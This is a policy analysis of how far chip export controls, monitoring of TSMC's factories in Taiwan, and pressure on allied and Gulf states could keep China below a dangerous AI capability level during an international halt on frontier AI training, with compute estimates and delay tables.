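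| Yearly chip growth | Yearly improvement in methods | *F* = 10 | *F* = 100 | *F* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.8 years | 5.7 years | 8.5 years |
| None | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in *F* adds the same number of years. If a coalition misjudged the dangerous level by a factor of ten, its deadline would be off by one and a half to six years.

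Export controls could keep China below a dangerous level indefinitely only if its computing power shrank at least as fast as its methods improved (*g* × *a* ≤ 1). If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, China would have to lose a third of its computing power every year. That could happen for a while if its chip factories stopped producing and its old chips wore out, but not once the factories could replace those chips.

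Measuring *F* from the models that Chinese companies have trained so far would be a mistake, because Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a 450th of the computing power that China's chips could have supplied in 100 days at the end of 2025. If the dangerous level needed 1,000 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, Beijing could in principle cover a factor of about 450 by concentrating the country's chips on one run. Progress would cover the remaining factor of a little over two in less than two years, even at the slower rate. Software faults and mismatched hardware would waste a good part of the total, but export controls do not prevent China from concentrating its chips.

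### How fast methods improve

At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every seven to eight months. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 has fallen roughly 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper computing. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within five months on far less compute, which suggests a much faster rate.

All three figures describe how few resources developers need to repeat what others have already achieved. A project beyond the frozen frontier would have nothing to copy, so it would need more experiments, which require chips. While the threefold rate held, companies were also adding computing power quickly, so researchers could run more experiments every year, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips.

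China also trains or employs a large share of the world's AI researchers, so a halt elsewhere would not remove all of the effort behind recent progress. As a rough guide, if each researcher contributes equally and half of them carry on, the yearly improvement would fall from threefold to the square root of three, or about 1.7-fold. It would fall further if the more productive half were outside China, and less if Chinese developers used their own models to automate research. A range of 1.5-fold to threefold seems reasonable for China working alone, although the evidence comes from a period when no country was working alone.

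### Rules made for a moving frontier

The present controls are meant to keep America ahead of China, while a halt would need them to keep China below a dangerous level. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological edge, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). America can keep that edge even if China progresses, as long as American companies progress faster.

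Officials could regard the H200 as safe to sell because American companies had moved on to better chips and exports were capped at a percentage of American sales. Under a halt, an older chip would remain just as useful to a country that refused to join. A cap that rose with American sales would also make no sense, because the danger would depend on the total number of chips in China.

The 12-million-TPP threshold is an absolute number, which is closer to what a halt needs, but it would have to fall every year to keep the same capability out of reach. If methods improved threefold each year, the limit would have to fall from 758 H100s today to 253 after one year and 84 after two. After about three and a half years it would be 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. BIS would then have to check the customers of very small data centres all over the world.

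Officials would also need a new way to tell whether the controls were working. They can now compare Chinese models with American ones, but under a halt they would have to estimate how far China was from a dangerous level of capability without knowing where that level is. They might learn that the controls had failed only after China had built a dangerous system.

A halt would also increase commercial pressure on export controls. Participating countries would stop buying chips for frontier training, and China would be the largest customer outside the halt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put China's AI market at $50 billion. Chipmakers that had lost much of their business at home would have a strong reason to lobby for exceptions, and smugglers would find more idle chips to buy.

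### What stricter denial would add

Congress is considering bills to close the gaps. They would let Congress review licences, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press allies to match American limits on chipmaking tools, according to Global News. Nvidia is developing software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips. Tighter controls have support in both parties. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat both said the chip trade had endangered national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In late November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised to tighten the rules if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances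 domestic alternatives*, 2026).

Had there been no smuggling up to 2025, China's stock at the end of 2026 would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.3 million. In the model, China would then reach the dangerous level about four months later if methods improved threefold a year, or about ten months later if they improved 1.5-fold. Keeping the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong out of Chinese data centres would delay it by about three months at the faster rate or seven at the slower one. These delays are useful in a race where companies worry about a six-month lead, but they are short compared with a halt of several decades.

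Stopping China's chip industry from growing would delay China longer. With *F* = 100 and methods improving 1.5-fold a year, stopping chip growth of 1.5-fold a year doubles the wait from 5.7 to 11.4 years. If methods improve threefold a year, stopping chip growth adds only about a year. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory therefore matter more to a long halt than controls on finished chips, and they depend on companies in allied countries as much as on American ones.

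Huang told lawmakers this week that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry, and he has long said that Chinese companies would come to depend on American technology if they could buy it. He has an obvious financial interest, but in the model his argument matters more in a long halt than in a short race. With *F* = 100 again, methods improving 1.5-fold and a flat stock, denying China the 600,000 H200s delays it by seven months. But if the denial made China's stock grow by just over 2% a year, that delay would disappear before China reached the dangerous level. If methods improved threefold, extra growth of about 6% would cancel the delay.

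Unlike Huang, Amodei predicts that sales would help China's chip industry. Beijing's behaviour also counts against Huang. It restricted imports of the H20 when Washington allowed them, and by August it was restricting some H200s too. Chinese leaders evidently wanted their own industry whether or not they could buy American chips. If they refuse to rely on American chips, offering to sell them more cannot keep them dependent, and withholding chips may add little to their existing motive to build their own.

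Denying China chips could still push its companies toward domestic ones. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that a long stop in Nvidia's shipments could hasten that move. Global Times has a reason to make controls look futile, but Ma's point is plausible because Huawei's software would benefit greatly if developers had no alternative. A coalition that pursued a halt without China could not avoid this effect, because it would have to deny China chips.

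### How much time controls could buy

As a plausible starting point, suppose that when the halt begins, the largest American training runs would have to be ten times larger to reach the dangerous level, and China has a sixteenth of the leading American companies' compute. *F* is then 10 × 16, or 160. If distillation has already closed two of the four doublings in that sixteenfold gap, a fourfold gap remains and *F* is 40.

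The table compares three policies, with an assumed growth rate for each. With open sales, China's stock triples every year. With chips denied but Chinese factories still expanding, it grows 1.5-fold a year, which would take it from 2.3 million H100-equivalents to nearly 12 million in four years. With a complete embargo on tools and memory as well, it stays flat.

| *F* | Yearly improvement in methods | Open sales | Chips denied, factories expand | Complete embargo |
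|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3-fold | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 40 | 1.5-fold | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 9.1 years |
| 160 | 3-fold | 2.3 years | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 160 | 1.5-fold | 3.4 years | 6.3 years | 12.5 years |

On these assumptions, denying China chips while its factories expand would delay it from reaching a dangerous level by one to three years. A complete embargo would delay it by two to nine years. The higher figures hold only if methods improve slowly, the dangerous level is still some way off, and the embargo is stricter than any so far.

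Supporters of export controls could fairly argue that the controls would achieve more in a halt than today's experience suggests. At the recent pace of the frontier, a 16-to-1 advantage in compute gives a lead of about 13 months. Once the frontier has stopped and China's stock of compute is flat, China would need two and a half years to make up the same difference if methods improve threefold a year, and almost seven if they improve 1.5-fold. The coalition would also gain leverage by cutting off China's access to rented machines, and it could use the extra years to persuade Beijing to join or to learn how to control advanced AI.

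Critics of the controls can point out that every delay in the table is temporary. The coalition would not know *F*, so it could not tell which row applied, and by the time the delay ended, the policy would have given China a grievance and a stronger chip industry. The US government has also reversed its chip policy several times since 2022, and a year of looser controls could undo much of what strict controls had gained.

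Controls alone could therefore support a pause of a few years, and perhaps a decade with luck and discipline. They could not support the decades-long halt that MIRI's draft allows for unless the dangerous level is extremely far away. Keeping China below that level for 30 years with a flat stock of chips would require *F* to be about 190,000 if methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, and 200 trillion if they improved threefold.

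## Taiwan's chip factories in a halt that leaves China out

Most of the AI chips that a coalition would want to count, cap or withhold come from factories in Taiwan. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. If China refused to join a halt, the coalition trying to restrain it would depend on factories about 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast.

### How much of the supply is still in Taiwan

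TSMC earned 72.5% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These figures include cheap chips for cars and household appliances. Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is more than 90%, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

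The share is even higher for AI chips. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong said of TSMC, "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories". There are a few exceptions. SMIC makes processors for Huawei, and Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) notes that Samsung has orders for one of Nvidia's AI chips, the Groq 3 LPU.

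TSMC also packages most of these chips, using a process called CoWoS, which mounts processors and memory side by side on a layer of silicon. TSMC aims to process about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Nvidia has reportedly reserved more than 60% of the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. Other packaging companies, the largest of which is Taiwan's ASE, mainly take the overflow.

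TSMC has spent five years building in Arizona, and its first plant there is the only one outside Taiwan that makes chips advanced enough for current AI systems.

| Plant | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | In production |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | Installing tools, production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona 3 | 2 nm and its successor | Tools due in September 2027 |
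| Arizona 4 | 2 nm and its successor | Site preparation began by July |
| Japan 1 | Older processes, for image sensors | In production |
| Japan 2 | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |
| Germany | Older processes, for cars and industry | Due to open by the end of 2027 |

The dates for Arizona come mainly from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and from TSMC's October results call, which 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) summarised. More plants will follow. Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) reports that on 4 December TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which would bring the total to $365 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that the latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still give $265 billion.

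Taiwan will remain central to advanced chipmaking for years. TSMC plans 13 new advanced chip and packaging plants there and only five or six abroad, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Taiwan's government also requires the company's foreign plants to stay at least two generations behind its domestic ones. Even chips made in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) reported in January that TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona would not reach mass production before 2028. The United States will account for only about 10% of the world's chip output by 2030, according to Jacobs, *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

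### Counting chips at the factory

A coalition would find new chips much easier to track than old ones, because nearly all of them start in the same place. Scher and colleagues rely on this concentration to keep new chips from slipping out of their monitoring system. Inspectors at TSMC's plants could keep accounts like those that nuclear inspectors keep for uranium:

processors made = processors packaged + processors scrapped + processors in stock

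If the two sides differ, some processors are missing. Packaging provides a second check, because each type of AI chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks and only a few companies sell those stacks.

The halt would require strict accounting of wafers. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 mm², roughly the size of an H100's. If half of them worked, nine wafers would yield the 290 chips needed for a 100-day run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, and about 4,500 would yield enough to repeat Grok 4's training run. Zeng puts TSMC's target for 3-nanometre production at 165,000 wafers a month, or about 5,500 a day. Inspectors would almost certainly notice the loss of most of a day's output, but they might overlook nine wafers.

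They would also need to know who was really buying. Huawei got millions of dies from TSMC by ordering through another company. American officials now presume that any advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer or packager can show otherwise. In November they made this presumption harder to overcome when the chip's designer lacks American approval, according to Morrison Foerster. A coalition could apply the same presumption to every order.

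### If the factories keep running

People in the coalition could still use existing AI models during a halt, so companies would still want chips to run them. TSMC could keep making those chips for registered data centres. Taiwan would retain its income, and the coalition would keep a large advantage in hardware. Nvidia's expected output for 2026, about 23 million H100-equivalents, is ten times China's estimated stock, including smuggled chips.

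China would get none of this output legally, but high production would make smuggling easier. If smugglers brought 2% of 23 million H100-equivalents into China each year, that would be 460,000, almost as many as they brought in during 2025.

Beijing would also have to work out why the coalition wanted so many chips. A coalition that had stopped training new frontier models but kept adding data centres could restart and quickly outspend any Chinese project. This could discourage China from racing, since a race would prompt the coalition to restart. It could also persuade Chinese leaders that the halt was a trick. China would have no inspectors in a system it had refused to join, so it would have to rely on satellite images, spies and whatever the coalition chose to publish.

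### If the coalition caps or stops output

If the coalition stopped making AI chips, smugglers could get only old ones and the halt would look more sincere. But the coalition's existing chips would wear out. Suppose it has 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which fail evenly over five years and are not replaced. If China starts with 2.3 million that wear out at the same rate, and makes between 120,000 and one million a year, it would have more working AI chips than the coalition after about four and a half to five years.

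The coalition could maintain its halt without Taiwan's chips, but it would need them to run the AI services it had promised to preserve and to try to catch up if China made a breakthrough. Capping chip production would therefore suit the coalition better than stopping it completely. To maintain a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents that each last five years, TSMC would have to make four million a year, about a sixth of Nvidia's 2026 output.

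A cap would have little effect on Huawei's production, since SMIC makes most of its processors. It would give Huawei a chance to sell to other countries outside the halt, which could no longer buy from Nvidia. It would also make China less inclined to join, because its share of the world's new AI chips would rise without any effort of its own.

Taiwan would bear much of the cost of a halt. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $27 billion, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Part of this comes from ordinary server processors, which a halt need not restrict. TSMC could also switch some production lines to other chips, as it already moves capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. But smartphones account for only 22% of its revenue, and phone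 makers would not suddenly need several times as many chips. Without compensation, Taiwan would have a strong reason to oppose a halt.

A long cap would also be hard to undo. Wei told investors that developing a new process, building the plants and reaching high volume takes more than five years. If TSMC let its engineers go, the coalition could not quickly expand production again. Its members would be less tempted to cheat, but their threat to resume the race would be weaker.

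### If China blockades or seizes the island

A blockade would cut off the coalition's chip supply even if nobody damaged a factory. Arizona's first plant, Samsung and Intel could replace only a small part of that supply. According to Jacobs, the Semiconductor Industry Association projected in 2022 that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%. Economists put the worldwide cost of an invasion at $10 trillion, according to sofokleous10.gr's *Το μυστικό «όπλο» αξίας 10 τρισ. της Ταϊβάν* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent has called the prospect "an economic apocalypse".

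Yet a blockade would damage the coalition's economy far more than it would damage the halt. Countries that have stopped frontier training don't need new chips to keep to it, and their existing data centres would run for several years. The greater danger to the halt is political, because members short of phones, cars and weapons might blame the halt for provoking China and offer to abandon it in return for an end to the blockade.

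A blockade would hurt China too. It buys nearly half of Taiwan's chips, sofokleous10.gr reports, and its companies would lose whatever Nvidia hardware they could still smuggle in. But Huawei would keep most of its processor supply. Today, a blockade would also cut off Chinese developers from the American chips they rent in third countries. Under a halt, the coalition would already have ended that access, so Beijing would have less to lose in AI by attacking, although the rest of its economy would be as exposed as before.

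War games suggest that Taiwan would be hard for China to capture but easier to isolate. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times. The invasion usually failed if Taiwan resisted and the United States joined the fighting at once, but the Americans lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. For *Lights Out?* (2025), they ran 26 games of a blockade and found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point, because the island imports almost all its fuel. Chip factories need uninterrupted power, so a blockade could stop production as well as exports. Both sets of games assumed that China had already decided to attack, so they did not test whether chips deter an attack.

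### Whether China could use captured factories

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force. He argued that an invasion would make its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and fault diagnosis. Liu had a reason to discourage an invasion, but the technical evidence supports him. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out that TSMC's most advanced plants cannot operate without ASML's machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines remotely if China invaded.

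Small interruptions already cause large losses. According to MForum.ru, a power failure at a gas supplier in 2025 halted TSMC's Arizona plant for a few hours, ruined thousands of wafers and wiped out 99% of the quarter's profit. The plant had its suppliers' full support at the time. TSMC's chief financial officer also told CNBC that the company sends hundreds of engineers back and forth between its Taiwanese sites when it introduces a new process, as reported in MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*. An occupying government would need those engineers to cooperate.

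China would therefore be unlikely to get advanced chips from captured factories within a year or two. In a halt lasting decades, however, Chinese engineers could take some machines apart for spares, study how the EUV tools work and try to restart the older lines, which use equipment closer to what SMIC already operates. No published war game or restart attempt shows how far they would get.

In the short run, China might gain more from chips already in the factories. TSMC held 87 days of inventory at the end of June. If AI chips made up the same share of that inventory as of TSMC's output, it would contain 87 days of Nvidia's production for 2026, or about 5.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's estimated stock. This is a loose upper bound, because much of the inventory would be raw material or half-finished wafers, some of the work happens in Arizona, and Chinese packagers would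 be short of memory for the processors. But even a tenth of it would be more than China gets from a year of smuggling, so in a crisis the coalition would have good reason to ship finished processors off the island first.

*Broken Nest* (2021), an article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, to make the island less worth taking. This would do little to slow Chinese AI. China's own AI chips come mostly from SMIC, and a coalition enforcing a halt would already be withholding TSMC's. Destroying the factories would deny China the inventory, the machines and a possible restart years later, but everyone else would immediately lose their main source of advanced chips. Disabling the machines remotely would deny China most of the same things, and TSMC could use the factories again if the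 invasion failed. A public threat to demolish them would also give Taiwan a reason to stay out of the halt.

### Does the silicon shield depend on AI?

Taiwan's former president Tsai Ing-wen popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in 2021. On this theory, China will not attack because its economy needs Taiwan's chips, and the United States will defend the island because the American economy needs them too. Sravan Kundojjala of SemiAnalysis expects the shield to hold until the end of the decade, because the most important factories will still be in Taiwan, and thinks an attack now would cause a worldwide depression. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government now hopes drones as well as chips will deter Beijing.

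The evidence that chips have kept the peace is weaker than it looks. According to an opinion article in The Straits Times, American intelligence agencies judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable. Chips may be deterring them, but China may also fear a failed landing, or its leader may think that waiting favors him. China also did not invade in the decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. Heavy trade does not reliably prevent war either. Pham and Scholten give the example of Russia, which invaded Ukraine despite its trade with Europe and then sold its energy elsewhere. They still think chips deter an invasion, but they credit the whole international supply network rather than TSMC alone, because an invader could seize the factories without gaining the network.

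Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that if Washington defends Taiwan for its chips, dependence on those chips could draw the United States into a war with nuclear-armed China.

A capped halt would reduce this dependence. Making four million H100-equivalents a year would take about 10,000 wafers a month at the yields assumed above, and TSMC planned for its first Arizona plant to produce 20,000 a month. Once packaging plants opened nearby, the United States could make the coalition's permitted AI chips at home. Critics of moving production out of Taiwan already warn that doing so makes an attack on the island more likely, and a halt would strengthen their case.

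However, Taiwan's chips mattered before the AI boom. Even without any revenue from high-performance computing, some of which a halt would allow, TSMC would still sell about $55 billion of chips a year. That is close to its total revenue of about $57 billion in 2021, when Tsai made her claim. If ordinary chips were valuable enough to protect Taiwan then, they should still offer some protection under a halt.

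Excluding China from chips might give it more reason to attack Taiwan. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that depends on a trade it expects to lose may fight to secure the supply, as Japan did when it seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War. But oil is easier to capture than a chip industry, and China has so far responded to American chip controls by building up its own industry, not by invading.

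Beijing could also want to deny the chips to its rivals. FP Analytics' warning of a Chinese move against Taiwan assumes a race that China expects to lose. A halt would remove this motive if Beijing believed the halt was real. Beijing would believe that more easily if the halt capped chip production than if it let the coalition's data centres grow.

The coalition could lower the risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan by continuing to sell China ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances, because China would lose that trade in a war. A complete embargo on chipmaking tools and memory would delay a Chinese superintelligence project the most, but it would raise the risk of an attack. It would force China to prepare its whole chip industry to do without foreign suppliers, and the better China succeeded, the less it would lose by attacking Taiwan.

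### Binding factories outside the United Nations

Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most countries do not recognise it as a state. A treaty open only to states would therefore leave out the government with authority over the world's most important chip factories. Scher and colleagues propose letting the Executive Council admit other states that have particular leverage over AI. Taiwan has that leverage, but many members would hesitate to call it a state.

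Beijing would object to almost any arrangement. When Taiwan and the United States agreed a trade deal in January, MEXC reported that China's foreign ministry firmly opposed any agreement between Taiwan and countries that have diplomatic relations with China. If China stayed outside the halt, it could not veto Taiwan's participation, but it could punish smaller members for accepting Taiwan. If China joined, it might claim that its signature covered Taiwan and demand a say in inspections there.

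The quickest way around the problem is for the United States to use its foreign direct product rule, which already covers TSMC's advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November changes kept the rule's worldwide reach. The United States could use it to ban AI chips or require licenses for them without asking Taiwan to sign anything. But the other members would then depend on a rule that one American administration could repeal, and the United States would be in charge of checking a limit that mainly restrained its own companies.

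Taiwan could also pass its own law making production licences depend on the coalition's limits, and it could invite foreign inspectors into the plants. Its government already decides which processes TSMC may use abroad, and it approved the company's plan to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan, according to Focus Taiwan.

Existing agreements show how to make such a promise international. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a category that does not require statehood. After Taiwan lost its membership in the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1970s, the agency continued to inspect the island's nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. A halt could copy that arrangement, with Taiwan, the United States and the coalition's inspectors as the three parties. The inspectors would then have access under both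 the agreement and American export law, so they would keep inspecting TSMC's output even if Washington changed its export rules.

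## US allies and Gulf states as possible holdouts

A US ally or partner could defeat a halt by training a dangerous model itself or by helping China train one. Data centres in dozens of countries receive AI chips from Taiwan, and a few of those countries are rich enough to fund a frontier AI project on their own. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar all plan very large data centres. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter more as suppliers, because they sell machines, chemicals and memory that China's chip industry needs.

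Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days takes about 145,000 H100s. One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips does roughly the work of 2.5 H100s, so 58,000 Blackwells would be enough. The table uses that ratio and counts orders for unspecified or mixed Nvidia chips as Blackwells. The figures for Europe, South Korea and Japan come from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), and those for Qatar and Israel from The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

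| Chips | Status | H100-equivalents | Share of 145,000 | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: first phase of Stargate UAE | Due by end of 2026 | 214,000 | 148% | G42 and its US partners |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's 2025 licence | Approved | 87,500 | 60% | State-controlled company |
| Qatar: QAI | Approved | 250,000 | 172% | State-owned company |
| Qatar: US-owned data centres | Approved | 500,000 | 345% | US companies |
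| France: Mistral's Bruno cluster | Running | 34,500 | 24% | Mistral |
| Germany: JUPITER supercomputer | Running | 23,500 | 16% | Public bodies |
| South Korea: Naver and SK Telecom | Running | 12,500 | 9% | Korean companies |
| South Korea: national programme | Announced | 650,000 | 448% | Government and Korean companies |
| Japan: SoftBank | Running | 10,000 | 7% | SoftBank |
| Israel: Nvidia's partners | Planned by 2030 | 500,000 | 345% | Not announced |

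Every running cluster in the table is well below the mark. The entries above it are still planned, approved or under construction, and plans often fail. Air Street Press still listed 100,000 chips for a Stargate site in Norway in July, but OpenAI has since dropped its Norwegian site and paused a British project because of energy costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

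### The Gulf states

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia and others. In August, Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reported the builder as saying that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and that customers would get the capacity in 2026. In October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) gave a less certain account of how far the work had progressed. A recent Saudi order allots 14 megawatts to about 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At that rate, the two buildings' 200 megawatts would power about 86,000.

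The Emirati government has unusually free access to chips. Under a 2025 agreement, the UAE could buy up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. A 2026 US rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register), then let G42, its subsidiary Core42 and Emirati government agencies buy advanced chips without a licence. The two companies lose this exemption after 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win a new approval. The deadline does not apply to the government agencies, so they could keep buying chips without a licence.

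The rule does not define an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that the clause baffled export-control experts. It might mean registering in a US state or selling a majority of the shares. A sale would help a halt because Washington could then give G42 orders directly, although the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi.

Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Washington gave the UAE generous access to AI chips because the country had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Washington might trade chip access for military help again during a halt.

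Saudi Arabia has narrower access. Its national AI company, Humain, is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund (51%) and the state oil company Aramco (49%), and it relies on a licence that the US government can revoke. In October Humain ordered about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, but The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain will dedicate 50 of the order's 84 megawatts to an unnamed American client. That leaves about 12,000 chips for Humain's own cloud. Half of these are next-generation Nvidia chips. If each of those does the work of four H100s, Humain's share equals about 39,000 H100s, a quarter of the mark. Humain also runs AMD chips and hopes to have three gigawatts of data centres by 2030, enough for over two million H100-equivalents.

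Gulf officials hoped that American chips would let G42 and Humain train their own frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. The Gulf states' record so far is modest, and they have bought machines faster than they have gathered people who can use them to train frontier models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, having trained its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens using Amazon's cloud. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's AI university built its reasoning model K2 Think on top of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

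A Gulf government could seize any chip on its territory, but using American-owned ones would be harder because their operators control the software and could lock the machines before leaving. Nvidia would also stop sending parts. G42 could not reach all of its own chips, since it keeps some in France and several US states.

The Gulf states would also struggle to withstand pressure. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore some of their data, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the UAE is considering smaller, scattered sites, some of them underground with air defences. These would be harder to bomb but less suited to large training runs. The UAE also hosts American forces and depends on the United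 States for protection from Iran, so Washington could pressure it in many ways without attacking anything.

### Europe, South Korea, Japan and Israel

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on the continent's future. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so Europe would have about 855,000, nearly six times the mark. But these chips are spread across many countries, and American companies own a lot of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71% of the world's AI compute. If their share were the same in Europe, everyone else there would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

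France is the European country most likely to attempt a frontier project. Mistral, its leading AI company, trained its Mistral Large 3 model of December 2025 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Those chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. With its new Bruno cluster, Mistral could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 14 months. Europe 2031 projects that the continent will have almost 21 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031. France's share would be 37%, enough for over five million H100-equivalents. Britain is further behind, and its largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI, has about 5,400 chips.

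France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so nobody would bomb their data centres, and their Security Council vetoes would protect them from UN sanctions. An embargo on chips would still work, because neither country makes advanced processors. A French refusal would probably do the most damage by setting an example, since other European governments would struggle to justify a halt to their own companies.

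South Korea comes closest to meeting the test's second condition, independence from foreign supplies. Samsung can manufacture advanced processors, and Samsung and SK Hynix lead the world in high-bandwidth memory. Both companies still need Dutch lithography machines and American design software. South Korea also has more experience building models than one would expect from its chip count. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) shows nine notable language models from South Korea in 2025, compared with six from Europe, two from Britain, 62 from China and 104 from the United States. Under the national programme, the government would receive about 50,000 of the 260,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 125,000 H100s and slightly below the threshold. But South Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea, and few governments would risk that protection for an AI project.

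Japan has strong chip toolmakers but little AI compute of its own, and its state-backed chipmaker Rapidus does not plan mass production until 2027. Israel has nuclear weapons and excellent engineers, and it could withstand military pressure better than any Gulf state. But most of its chips have not yet arrived, and the United States would have to keep approving the shipments. Holland & Knight notes that under the November rule, Israeli firms that design advanced chips cannot get the "authorized" status open to designers in Taiwan and many allied countries, and must seek individual approval.

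### What a country without chip factories could achieve

China could replace at least some of its worn-out chips. Most of the countries in the table could not, so an embargo would put a ceiling on what they could train. If a stock of *S* chips wears out evenly over five years while methods improve by a factor *a* each year, its effective compute after *t* years is

*S* × (1 − *t*/5) × *a*ᵗ

Better methods outweigh the lost chips at first, then the losses win. Effective compute peaks after 5 − 1/ln *a* years.

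| Yearly improvement in methods | Peak after | Effective compute at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 years | 1.4 times the starting level |
| 3-fold | 4.1 years | 16 times the starting level |

The first phase of Stargate UAE could perform one and a half training runs the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. An Emirati project cut off from new chips would peak at the equivalent of two such runs if progress were slow, and 24 if it were fast. Two would be dangerous only if the dangerous level were very close to the 2025 frontier.

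A small country could hardly improve its AI methods threefold a year by itself, but it could if Chinese developers worked openly outside the halt and kept publishing what they learned. China's absence would therefore make the Gulf states considerably more dangerous as holdouts, even if China never supplied them with chips.

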